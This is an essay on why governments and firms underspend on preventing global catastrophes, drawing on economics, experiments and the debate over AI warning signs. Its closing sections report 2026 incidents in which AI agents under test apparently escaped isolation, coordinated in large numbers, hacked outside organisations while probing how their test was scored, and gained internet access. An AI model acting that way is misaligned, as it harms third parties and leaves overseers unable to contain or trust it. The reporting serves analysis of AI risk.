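The problem is worse when whoever creates a risk also collects most of the gain. Suppose a firm plans a project that would bring the world $20 billion in benefits, of which the firm keeps $15 billion. Without precautions, the project has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion. The firm would go bankrupt and lose everything it owns, say $100 billion, so it bears 1% of the damage. Its home country bears 10%. The firm could take three precautions:

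| Precaution | Cost | Cut in the risk | Worth to the firm | Worth to its country | Worth to the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff training | $0.5 billion | 1% to 0.4% | $0.6 billion | $6 billion | $60 billion |
| Outside inspection | $2 billion | 0.4% to 0.1% | $0.3 billion | $3 billion | $30 billion |
| Backup containment | $5 billion | 0.1% to 0.02% | $0.08 billion | $0.8 billion | $8 billion |

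The firm pays for training but not for inspection or containment. A government that counted only its own country's losses would insist on inspection as well, but not on containment. Only someone who counted everyone's losses would want all three.

With training alone, the firm has an expected gain of $14.1 billion, while the world as a whole has an expected loss of $20.5 billion. With every precaution in place, the world would gain $10.5 billion and the firm would still make about $7.5 billion. Taking every precaution would therefore reduce the firm's expected gain by $6.6 billion, and nobody has offered to make up the difference.

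Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, warn that competition may also lead companies and nations racing to build artificial general intelligence to cut corners on safety. They also describe a "winner's curse". Suppose ten firms each estimate how dangerous a new system is, and their estimates vary but are right on average. The firm with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release the system, so the decision falls to the firm that most underestimates the danger.

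### What changes when nobody survives

Societies normally correct some of this by pushing losses back onto whoever caused them. Victims sue, insurers charge careless firms more, and voters throw out governments that let disasters happen. These all require survivors, and extinction would leave nobody to sue, pay a claim or vote. Past a certain size, a disaster therefore stops getting more expensive for the firm that causes it. Fear of liability helped make the scientists at Asilomar cautious, but they had in mind a laboratory accident whose survivors could sue.

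A regulator can still act beforehand, for instance by punishing unsafe practices whether or not they have done harm. But it has no past claims to use in deciding how large the penalties should be.

On the other hand, the head of an AI company would die in an extinction along with everyone else, whereas a rich person may hope to avoid the worst of climate change by moving. Muehlhauser gave this as one reason for hope in 2013, and it does mean that hardly anyone with power wants the catastrophe to happen.

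It's less clear that this makes them careful enough. American agencies put a price on safety by looking at what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. Shulman and Thornley cite the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, $11.8 million for each life saved on average. At that rate, a person should accept a 0.4% chance of death for about $47,000. A founder who valued his own life a hundred times as highly would still take the risk for $5 million, and his shares might gain far more than that. Self-preservation gives him a reason to count only his own death, so he will weigh the deaths of the other eight billion people only if he cares about them or somebody makes him.

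### Games in which groups pay to avoid a loss

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on how groups behave when they must pay together to prevent a loss. Players in groups of six each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, knowing what the others had given in the round before. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If it didn't, they all risked losing that money. The probability of loss was 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group, and the players knew it from the start.

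A player who gave a fair share of the target, €20, had €20 left. If nobody gave anything, a player would keep an average of €4 when the risk was 90%, €20 when it was 50%, and €36 when it was 10%. Cooperation was therefore clearly worthwhile only at 90%. Half of the ten groups reached the target at 90%, compared with one in ten at 50% and none at 10%.

A success rate of one half is poor, given that every member had a strong interest in success. The groups that failed at 90% fell only slightly short, which *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (2012) describes as the worst possible outcome. Their members paid nearly the full cost of prevention and then probably lost the rest of their money anyway.

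No group in the game paid enough to avert a 10% risk of loss, but this doesn't show that people will never pay to avert a 10% risk of extinction. Preventing the loss cost each player half of what he had, so refusing was sensible. Preventing an existential catastrophe might cost a few per cent of income, and everyone's life is at stake. The 90% games are closer to that situation because prevention in them was also worth much more than it cost.

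Milinski's players also knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid disaster. In 2012 two economists reported that cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain where that threshold was. Groups that knew the threshold almost always met it, and they did about as well when the size of the loss was uncertain.

People can have less reason to pay to prevent a disaster when they don't know how much money is needed. Suppose ten players must together contribute 150 counters, at €1 each, or lose €30 apiece. If the other nine have given 15 each, holding back even one counter would save the tenth player €1 and cost him €30. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 100 to 200. An extra counter cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €3 to the whole group but only 30 cents to the player who gives it, so he does better by keeping his euro.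 If the range were only ten counters wide, each counter would cut the risk by ten points and be worth €3 to him alone, so he would give again. In this example, he gains by giving only if the range is narrower than 30 counters.

Theory thus predicts a dividing line between uncertainty that groups can cope with and uncertainty they can't. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up to their 2012 experiment, and found that behaviour changed sharply around the predicted line.

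This is bad news for AI alignment, where nobody knows how much work is enough. A country can't tell whether its contribution would make the difference, so it has an excuse to leave the job to others. Experts also disagree about how much harm misaligned AI would do, but this evidence suggests that disagreement matters less.

The timing of contributions matters too. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) studied it using a mathematical model in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. When the risk of disaster was low, the only stable outcome was that nobody gave. High risks favoured outcomes in which groups gave enough to prevent disaster. At intermediate risks, groups did better if they could contribute over several rounds instead of just one, and this helped larger groups most. This is probably because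 early contributions let players see who is willing to contribute and respond to it. If so, countries that put off all their spending until the last moment also lose the chance to build trust.

Players seem to hurry when they don't know how long they have. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, about two thirds of the twelve groups that knew the game would last ten rounds reached their target. Groups that were unsure when it would end contributed earlier, but fewer of them succeeded. AI and pandemics also lack a known deadline, which may not make everyone procrastinate but still makes success less likely.

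The players in these games risked pocket money, not extinction, and they knew the odds. They also could not pass a law that made everyone pay, so the games are a better model of governments dealing with one another than of citizens within a country. But real governments can negotiate for years, punish free riders with tariffs and pay poorer countries to join in, as they did over ozone.

Failure can also be harder to recover from in reality than in the laboratory. Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on Milinski's experiment, told the news agency IPS that groups that failed could learn from it and do better if they played again. That is a reason for hope about climate change, where people can respond to early damage, but an extinction would leave no one to learn from it.

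### What voters reward

Within a country, a government can overcome free riding by taxing everyone, but its willingness to do so depends partly on what wins votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American election returns with federal spending on natural disasters. It found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one. It also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in future damage, so voters were rewarding the worse investment. Relief is easier for voters to notice because it brings cheques and pictures of the president touring the damage, while a levee that holds gets little news coverage.

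Surveys suggest that voters care about disaster preparedness as much as relief, although politicians tend to assume that the public prefers relief (2035 Initiative, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor published in 2022). If so, legislators could gain votes by spending more on preparedness.

People can support preparedness in a survey without giving anything up, though, whereas Healy and Malhotra studied actual votes. The findings are also easy to reconcile, because voters may like preparedness when a pollster brings it up and still not know, on election day, how much of it their government has bought. To win votes, politicians would then have to publicize the spending as well as approve it, and publicizing it is harder when the benefit is that nothing happened.

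Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino found that Americans with medium or high exposure to disasters, such as those in fire-prone parts of California or on hurricane coasts, were no more willing to fund preparedness than people with little exposure. They suggest that living through a disaster may teach people little about the benefits of preparing, and may even strengthen their belief that relief works best, because relief is what they see. Their finding is consistent with pandemic budgets shrinking again after COVID-19.

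Politicians can't save money on preventing extinction and then win votes with relief afterward, so they have one less reason to neglect prevention. But a government that prevents an extinction can never show voters the disaster it prevented.

### The cost-benefit case

The incentives described so far favour underspending, but Shulman and Thornley argue that governments have an ordinary reason to spend far more, even without any concern for distant generations. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the risks are independent, the total is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the chance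 of dying in a car accident.

They propose a list of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade, and assume that these would cut the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine. A cut of 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
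2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive, and that alone exceeds the cost. All these assumptions are unfavorable to the proposal. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. Using the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate as well would make them more than 20 times the cost.

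The case depends on how much the programme would reduce risk, and they have no direct evidence of that. They ask readers to imagine thousands of worlds like ours, differing in the ways we are uncertain about, and to judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar. On their most cautious assumptions, the programme breaks even at about one in 1,600. A reduction of that size seems plausible for the programme as a whole, but pandemic measures make up nearly all of the itemised cost. AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion over the decade, and it is least clear what that money would achieve.

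A government could also accept the calculation but doubt its inputs. Nobody has observed a catastrophe on this scale, so the estimates rest on near misses, trends and judgement. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the AI estimates are the most speculative. But if the true risk and the amount by which the measures reduce it were both half as large as in their best estimate, the programme's benefits would still be more than twice its cost.

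Shulman and Thornley base their case for preventing catastrophes on citizens' self-interest for a political reason. If governments treated the loss of all future generations as an overwhelming harm, they would have to impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny cuts in risk, and voters would remove them from office. A policy based on what citizens would pay for their own safety would require little that they don't already want. Shulman and Thornley argue that it would also reduce existential risk almost as much.

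In a 2025 paper, the economist Charles Jones reached a similar conclusion about AI alone. He notes that during COVID-19, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high. Standard estimates of the value of life also imply that people would give up more than a year's GDP per head to avoid a 1% chance of dying. Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk can make sense even if future generations count for nothing. In the United States, that would be around $300 billion a year, far more than anyone spends on AI alignment.

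The answer depends heavily on how much risk the money removes. In the simplest version of the calculation,

benefit per person = value of a life × risk × share of the risk removed.

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone over ten years, and a steady programme would halve that risk. At $11.8 million per life, the programme is worth $59,000 per person, or $5,900 a year, which is roughly 7% of American GDP per head. If it removed only a twentieth of the risk, it would be worth $590 a year, or less than 1%. Anyone who thinks more money would do almost nothing for alignment can therefore accept Jones's values and still reject the spending.

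### Will richer societies buy more safety?

These calculations show that the money would be well spent, but not that anyone will spend it. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) offers a reason to expect this spending. It treats safety as a luxury, which people buy more of as they grow richer.

In their model, technology at level A sets the most that a society could consume. The society actually consumes a fraction x of this and gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky processes, for instance, or by paying for pandemic detection. The yearly risk of existential catastrophe is

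δ = k × A^α × x^β,

where k is a constant, α measures how fast technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly sacrifice lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α. In their simulation α is 1 and β is 2, so doubling the level of technology doubles the risk if people sacrifice nothing. If people keep consuming only what they did before, x falls to one half, and the risk is 2 × ¼, or half of what it was. Growth thus gives a society the option of becoming safer without becoming any poorer.

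Whether it takes the option depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When consumption doubles, the value of one more dollar falls by half if γ is 1, and by about 65% if γ is 1.5. If γ is above 1, giving up a tenth of their consumption hurts people less as they get richer, while the future that a catastrophe would destroy stays at least as valuable. The risk rises at first, but a planner who weighs the two will eventually shift so much towards safety that the risk falls towards zero. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve.

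In the model, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Otherwise the risk never falls fast enough, and catastrophe comes sooner or later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite economic evidence that γ is above 1 and use 1.5 in their simulation.

The simulation's results are less comforting than the general result. It uses illustrative numbers and starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In the simulation, the yearly risk of catastrophe has risen to about 0.1% today and peaks at just under 0.2% around 2049. Even with ideal policy, humanity's chance of surviving from now on is about 65%, partly because the planner discounts the future by 2% a year.

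This ideal planner also spends nothing on safety until the risk is about to peak. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this potentially unappealing and explain that a small change to the formula would make the spending start earlier, while the risk is still rising. Late spending is the right policy in the basic model because the risk in any year depends on what people give up in that year. The model therefore assumes that money can buy safety immediately, without years of research first. If that assumption is false, the planner has to start well before the peak.

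Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude from the model that faster growth usually makes humanity safer, because humanity then spends less time at the dangerous levels of technology. Jumping ahead ten years today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. This conclusion applies to risks that come from having a technology. When the risk comes from developing one, as it may with the first AI systems more capable than people, the effect of speed is ambiguous. In Jones's earlier models of that kind, speed doesn't change the total risk, and the only way to lower it without policy is to stop before the most dangerous step.

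### Thorstad's objection

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad calls an earlier version of this argument one of the best reasons to think humanity will soon be much safer, but he doubts it works. He was responding to a 2020 draft by Aschenbrenner in which consumption drove the risk. That assumption makes sense for climate change, where burning fuel does the damage, but most people who worry about extinction fear AI and engineered viruses, which become more dangerous as technology advances, whatever people consume. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model puts technology directly into the formula for risk. They say the model is robust to Thorstad's criticism, and on this point they seem to be right.

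Thorstad also doubts that a society can always buy safety by moving workers and money into it. In his example, stockpiling food would help a little against an asteroid strike, but full protection requires the ability to deflect a large asteroid, and somebody could use the same technology to steer one towards the Earth. Ord thinks research on deflection would be a bad idea for that reason. Thorstad's worry applies to the newer model too, because it assumes that β exceeds α, which means that enough sacrifice can always outpace the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose this assumption because humanity has no hope in the model without it. People can always lower the risk from AI by not building the system, but how much safety a research budget buys is an open question.

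Thorstad's most damaging objection is that the argument assumes people divide their resources optimally, although free riding between countries, election cycles and ordinary biases all lead them to underspend on safety. He finds that greater unity would help only up to a point. A country with 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as much reason to act if it came to care about everyone, but the most hopeful forecasts require risk to fall by a far larger factor.

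Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their conclusion depends on good policy. They note that Shulman and Thornley think current policy is far from optimal, and that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse the benefits of growth. Their result is therefore best read as a claim about what richer societies will want. Growing wealth makes people willing to pay more for safety and gives a government more to spend if it decides to act, but it doesn't stop each country from waiting for the others to act first.

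### When spending pays and still doesn't happen

If the cost-benefit case is even roughly right, governments are passing up spending that would benefit their own citizens. One explanation is that ministers may not believe the risk is anywhere near 1%, in which case money should follow once the evidence convinces them. The other is that they wouldn't act even if they believed it, because the benefits are spread over the whole world and voters don't notice them. Better evidence alone would then do little to increase funding.

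Pandemics help separate these explanations, because the case for preparing doesn't depend on speculative forecasts. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad comes about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, which is more than their pandemic measures would cost. Yet even after COVID-19, Congress didn't fund the $88 billion plan that forms the largest part of their programme. Some members may have distrusted the plan or the agencies that would run it. But disbelief in the danger can't be the whole explanation, so proving that AI is dangerous may not be enough to get preventive work funded.

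Money could still come if governments changed who pays and who gains. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. Similarly, a rule that bound every AI company would let each one pay for precautions without falling behind its rivals. A company that was ahead on AI safety might even support strict rules, much as DuPont supported the ozone treaty when it had substitutes to sell. These arrangements take time to negotiate, which delays the response even after everyone agrees about the threat.

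The same failure gives private donors an opportunity. When governments don't fund every safety measure worth its cost, some of the best measures may still lack funding, and a donor can pay for one without persuading any country to contribute. A gift would add little if governments already funded all of those measures.

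## Whether warning signs come, and whether people act on them

A frightening event can attract funding that a cost-benefit calculation could not, as the Chelyabinsk meteor did for NASA's planetary defence budget. The case for waiting is much stronger if AI will cause a similar event that alarms governments without ruining them while there is still time to act.

A warning sign is any observation that makes a danger look closer or more likely, such as a test in which an AI system deceives its user. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses "fire alarm" for something rarer, an event that makes it common knowledge that acting on the danger is acceptable, meaning that everybody knows this, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger of the same kind. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an online explainer, gives the example of an AI that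 tries to break out of a laboratory. In its example of a fire alarm, an AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and people widely agree that human-level reasoning will soon follow.

A warning shot is useful only if people outside the laboratory can see it and trace it to the danger in question rather than to bad luck or a careless employee. It must also be survivable and come early enough to leave time for the whole response, from recognition to deployment. These conditions conflict. When a weak system misbehaves, there may be plenty of time to respond, but people can blame the failure on the system's weakness. A failure by a very capable system would be harder to dismiss, but it would leave less time to respond and might kill more people.

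### Why Yudkowsky expects no alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2017) answered people who wanted to postpone alignment work until artificial general intelligence (AGI) was closer. He thought they were waiting, knowingly or not, for a signal that would never come.

He began with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire in a small room, some alone and some in groups of three. A psychology textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, describes what happened next. After a few minutes the experimenters let in white smoke through a vent, and it filled the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported it. Someone reported it in only three of the eight groups, although the smoke grew thick enough to make the students cough. When a student's two companions were actors told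 to ignore the smoke, 10% of students reported it.

If three people each had an independent 75% chance of speaking up, at least one would do so in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone actually spoke up in only 38% of groups, so being with others made people much less likely to act. Eight groups is a small sample, but Yudkowsky had read several replications and thought the effect was obvious.

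His explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky. Each person acts calm while checking how the others react, sees only calm people, and decides that nothing is wrong. Most fire alarms are false, so an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, yet it gets people out of the building. He thinks the alarm works because everyone knows that nobody will look silly for leaving.

Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, contrasts this with a study of video recordings of real public fights in several countries. Bystanders usually stepped in, and somebody was more likely to help when more people were around. The two findings may be compatible, because people can easily recognise a fight but could mistake smoke from a vent for steam. If so, the smoke experiment is a guide to how people treat ambiguous dangers, and the danger from AI is still ambiguous.

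Yudkowsky gives several reasons why no event will end the ambiguity. Even the inventors of a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and in 1942 he supervised the first one. People further from the work are even less able to judge, because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed team knows, not the average expert. Szilard is a partial counterexample, because he foresaw the chain reaction. But the War Office turned him down, which fits Yudkowsky's further point that when somebody forecasts correctly, nobody else knows to listen.

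Experts also tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their work feels with the tools they have. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But companies always pay leading researchers to work on what is still difficult, so a researcher who waits for the work to feel easy before worrying may never start.

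Yudkowsky also doubted that confident forecasts were well founded. At a conference where most of a panel agreed that AGI was far away, he asked the panelists for the least impressive feat that they were sure AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One predicted that programs would not reach 80% on a test of common-sense reading, on which they then scored between 50% and 60%. Soon afterwards a paper reported scores of up to 70%. He also cited a survey in which one group of AI researchers put even odds on machines being able to do every occupation within 121 years, while another group put even odds on machines being able to do every task within 44. Commenters pointed out that the first group had already given dates for several individual occupations, and may have chosen a later date for all occupations to stay consistent. That might partly explain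 the gap, but it is little evidence that the researchers had thought carefully about the date.

Finally, each achievement is weaker evidence of general progress in AI than it looked in advance. Before 1997, some people thought a computer would need something like general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, they learnt a little about progress in AI, but mostly that a machine can play chess without general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go in 2016, was better evidence of general progress. He acknowledged that anyone could argue the opposite, and that nobody could check how soon artificial general intelligence usually follows a victory at Go, because there is only one Earth to observe.

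Events since 2017 have mostly supported his view. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as feats that people once proposed as signals. It finds that AI has now managed them all without most people concluding that AGI was imminent.

His argument is mainly about the date of AGI, though, and people can prepare for a danger without knowing its date, as NASA did for asteroids. The argument does rule out a plan to do nothing until the signs become undeniable. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers see an alien fleet that will land in thirty years. In Yudkowsky's view, somebody who wants to wait should be able to produce a schedule of what has to start when, and if he has none, he is only procrastinating. In the terms used earlier, he would need an estimate of the response time. MIRI's *October 2017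 Newsletter* (2017) quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that if people wait, they will act too late to help much in the best case, and in the average case they will not act until it is essentially over.

### Grace's reply

Katja Grace, whose studies of Szilard and Asilomar looked for early action on risks, agreed with about half of this but thought the metaphor was wrong even about fires (Grace 2021). In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, and the participant sitting among actors still stayed put. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do, then readily obeyed a person in a safety vest. She also mentioned a 1979 fire at a Woolworths shop that killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some diners had apparently been reluctant to leave their meals, though she was not sure this explained the deaths.

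If alarms are this unreliable, people must usually escape danger in some other way. Grace thinks they do it gradually, without needing a moment when everyone agrees. For example, one person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs and thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Fear of embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it. She thinks the same thing happened with ozone depletion. A few worried researchers looked for evidence, the US National Academy of Sciences supported them in 1976, and bans followed.

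Yudkowsky advises people to act now because he thinks no better signal is coming. Grace advises them to read the signs as they appear and correct for a bias towards calm. Someone whose best guess is that AI needs no attention yet should not change their mind merely because there will be no alarm.

She also noticed that fire alarms depend on people who install the detector, write the rule that everyone must leave, and enforce it. People can write such a cautious rule without looking frightened, because no fire is burning when they write it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay similarly argued that people react to alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood. Companies and governments could likewise agree beforehand to stop an AI project if a test gives a particular result, regardless of how anyone feels at the time.

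A reader of Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* replied that natural alarms may well be rare, but that this is the problem. Ways of creating common knowledge take money and effort, so they won't exist for a danger on which nobody has spent any. Grace wrote that the gradual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge", although she did not think it hopeless. So both expect concern to grow unevenly as evidence builds up. Their important disagreement is about speed, and in the case of ozone there was time for a slow process.

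### When a disaster changes policy

Political scientists have studied how governments react after disasters. John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that draws officials' attention to a problem they had been neglecting. He thought policy changes when officials are paying attention to a problem, somebody has a solution ready and the political mood allows it, all at the same time.

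Thomas Birkland made the idea precise enough to test. Under his definition, given in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or reveals that harm could follow, and the harm is concentrated on a particular place or group. Policy-makers and the public learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand which of them will lead a government to act.

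Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil along the coast of Alaska. Anybody could see the damage, and public outrage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station changed the law less. Its effects were intangible, and people had already taken sides over nuclear power.

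Congress could move quickly after the *Exxon Valdez* spill partly because it had already spent fourteen years arguing about what to do. That early work had seemed to be getting nowhere, but it produced the solution that Congress finally had the votes to pass after the spill. If AI brings a warning shot, how governments respond will similarly depend on whether somebody has already drafted workable rules and found safety measures worth requiring.

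DeLeo and colleagues report that an event is more likely to change policy if it is sudden, because officials can treat the harm as unforeseeable and so escape blame. Severe or widespread damage also makes change more likely. A single event usually isn't enough, and governments are more likely to change course after several have exposed the same problem. Where people disagree bitterly, even repeated tragedies may change little. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States but seldom lead to new policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the cause. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) describes a milder form of this conflict after natural disasters and industrial accidents, when groups with something at stake try either to expand the issue or to contain it.

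Attention then fades, in a pattern the economist Anthony Downs described in 1972. People discover a problem with alarm, realise what it would cost to solve, and lose interest. The opportunity to change policy lasts roughly as long as the press and the public follow the disaster and the recovery. Even a new law doesn't prove that anyone has learnt anything, since many such laws just give existing agencies more money without any review of whether their programmes work.

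### What COVID-19 suggests about slow AI progress

COVID-19 fits Birkland's definition badly, because it was neither sudden nor, to experts, unexpected, and it struck everywhere. DeLeo and colleagues counted mentions of infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and in the record of debates in Congress from 1995 to 2020. The pandemic profoundly affected both, but they found little sign that policy-makers had drawn lessons for similar dangers. They wrote within a year or so of the outbreak, too early to be sure, but what later happened to the pandemic budgets suggests that they were right.

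A slow disaster of this sort may be a better model for AI than an oil spill. In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna used the pandemic to ask how well people would handle AI if it advanced gradually. She adopted Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Progress at that pace should give people time to learn from milder cases, act on warning signs and agree that the problem is serious.

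COVID-19 also gave people those chances, and she thought they had wasted most of them. Governments had been through the SARS epidemic of 2003 but failed to apply its lessons to a different virus. After the warning signs of February 2020, many lost a month in which they could have stocked up on protective equipment and expanded testing. As late as March, articles were dismissing the disease as no worse than flu. AI developers could make a similar mistake by fixing a fault in one system without asking how the same fault would affect a more general one.

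Krakovna later added examples from later in the pandemic. The British government delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because it did not want to "cancel Christmas", though it already knew that prompt lockdowns work much better. Britain and Canada banned travel to keep out the Omicron variant when it was already spreading at home. These cases are more troubling than the confusion of early 2020 because governments could no longer blame inexperience.

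One reader of the post objected to the comparison because the virus spread in weeks and a slow takeoff would last years. Krakovna agreed that the response during 2020 was a better guide to AI that advances over months. For a slow takeoff, she thought the better guide was how ready countries had been before 2020. That version of the analogy is no more encouraging, since countries had years to prepare and let budgets shrink. Another reader thought the pandemic had posed new problems that experience could not have solved. For example, a country short of masks would normally buy them from a country without an epidemic, but in 2020 there was no such country. Krakovna replied that anyone who expected a global respiratory pandemic could have foreseen the shortage.

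The comparison is also weaker because developers can stop training an AI system if they choose to, whereas no government could order the virus to stop spreading. How readily developers would stop was largely guesswork until 2026.

### The breaches of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that it had been attacked a few days earlier. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an environment it believed was isolated. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which OpenAI had not intended, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to find out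 how the test was scored.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that a wave of similar admissions followed, including one about the hacking of an Australian government website. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported that three of Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents going back to April. In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

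These events come very close to the textbook warning shot, in which an AI tries to break out of a laboratory. They were survivable and did come to light, but slowly. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until four days after the victim had gone public, and about three months passed between Anthropic's earliest case and its disclosure. At both companies, the people running the tests believed that the systems could not reach anyone outside. If no outside victim had complained, the public might have learnt much less.

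It is harder to say whether people could trace the breaches to misalignment. The agents pursued a test through means that nobody had approved and at a stranger's expense, which looks like a larger version of the failures that worry alignment researchers. On the other hand, OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, and a sceptic can say that a company told its software to break into things and then left a gap in the fence. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used both descriptions when the state sued OpenAI in November. He called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", and also blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. (The number is an allegation in a lawsuit.)

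The choice of description affects the remedy. Better isolation will fix the problem if the cause was weak containment, and OpenAI moved its training into offline environments after the September incident, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). But if the problem was what the agents were trying to do, isolation only delays it until somebody puts a similar system to work on the open internet. The incidents were good evidence that companies can lose track of their systems, but people could still disagree about the deeper problem, much as Yudkowsky had predicted.

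### What the incidents caused, and what was already happening

In August OpenAI paused part of its training of frontier models, the most capable kind, and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) connects the pause with an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. Axios reported that the pause covered two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release. After the September incident OpenAI paused training again, this time for 11 days. According to Radar Digital, training restarted on 1 October.

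Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The incidents may be only part of the reason, since a model that fails such a test is a poor product anyway. But the same fault had just made headlines, and a release that went wrong would have harmed OpenAI far more than it would have before the incidents.

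Anthropic's decisions are harder to attribute to the breach. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, it proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the pace needed managing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. The essay came two months after the breach, but Amodei also wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, which would have worried him even without the breach.

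A second essay followed on 30 November. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if its safeguards were not good enough by then. Smaller research projects at Anthropic continued during the delay. He said that no safety incident had caused it. Anthropic had sold shares to the public eleven days earlier, which gave him a reason to play down accidents, so his statement doesn't settle the matter. If it is true, the delay is evidence that a company can slow down because of problems it expects, which would be more encouraging than another reaction to an accident.

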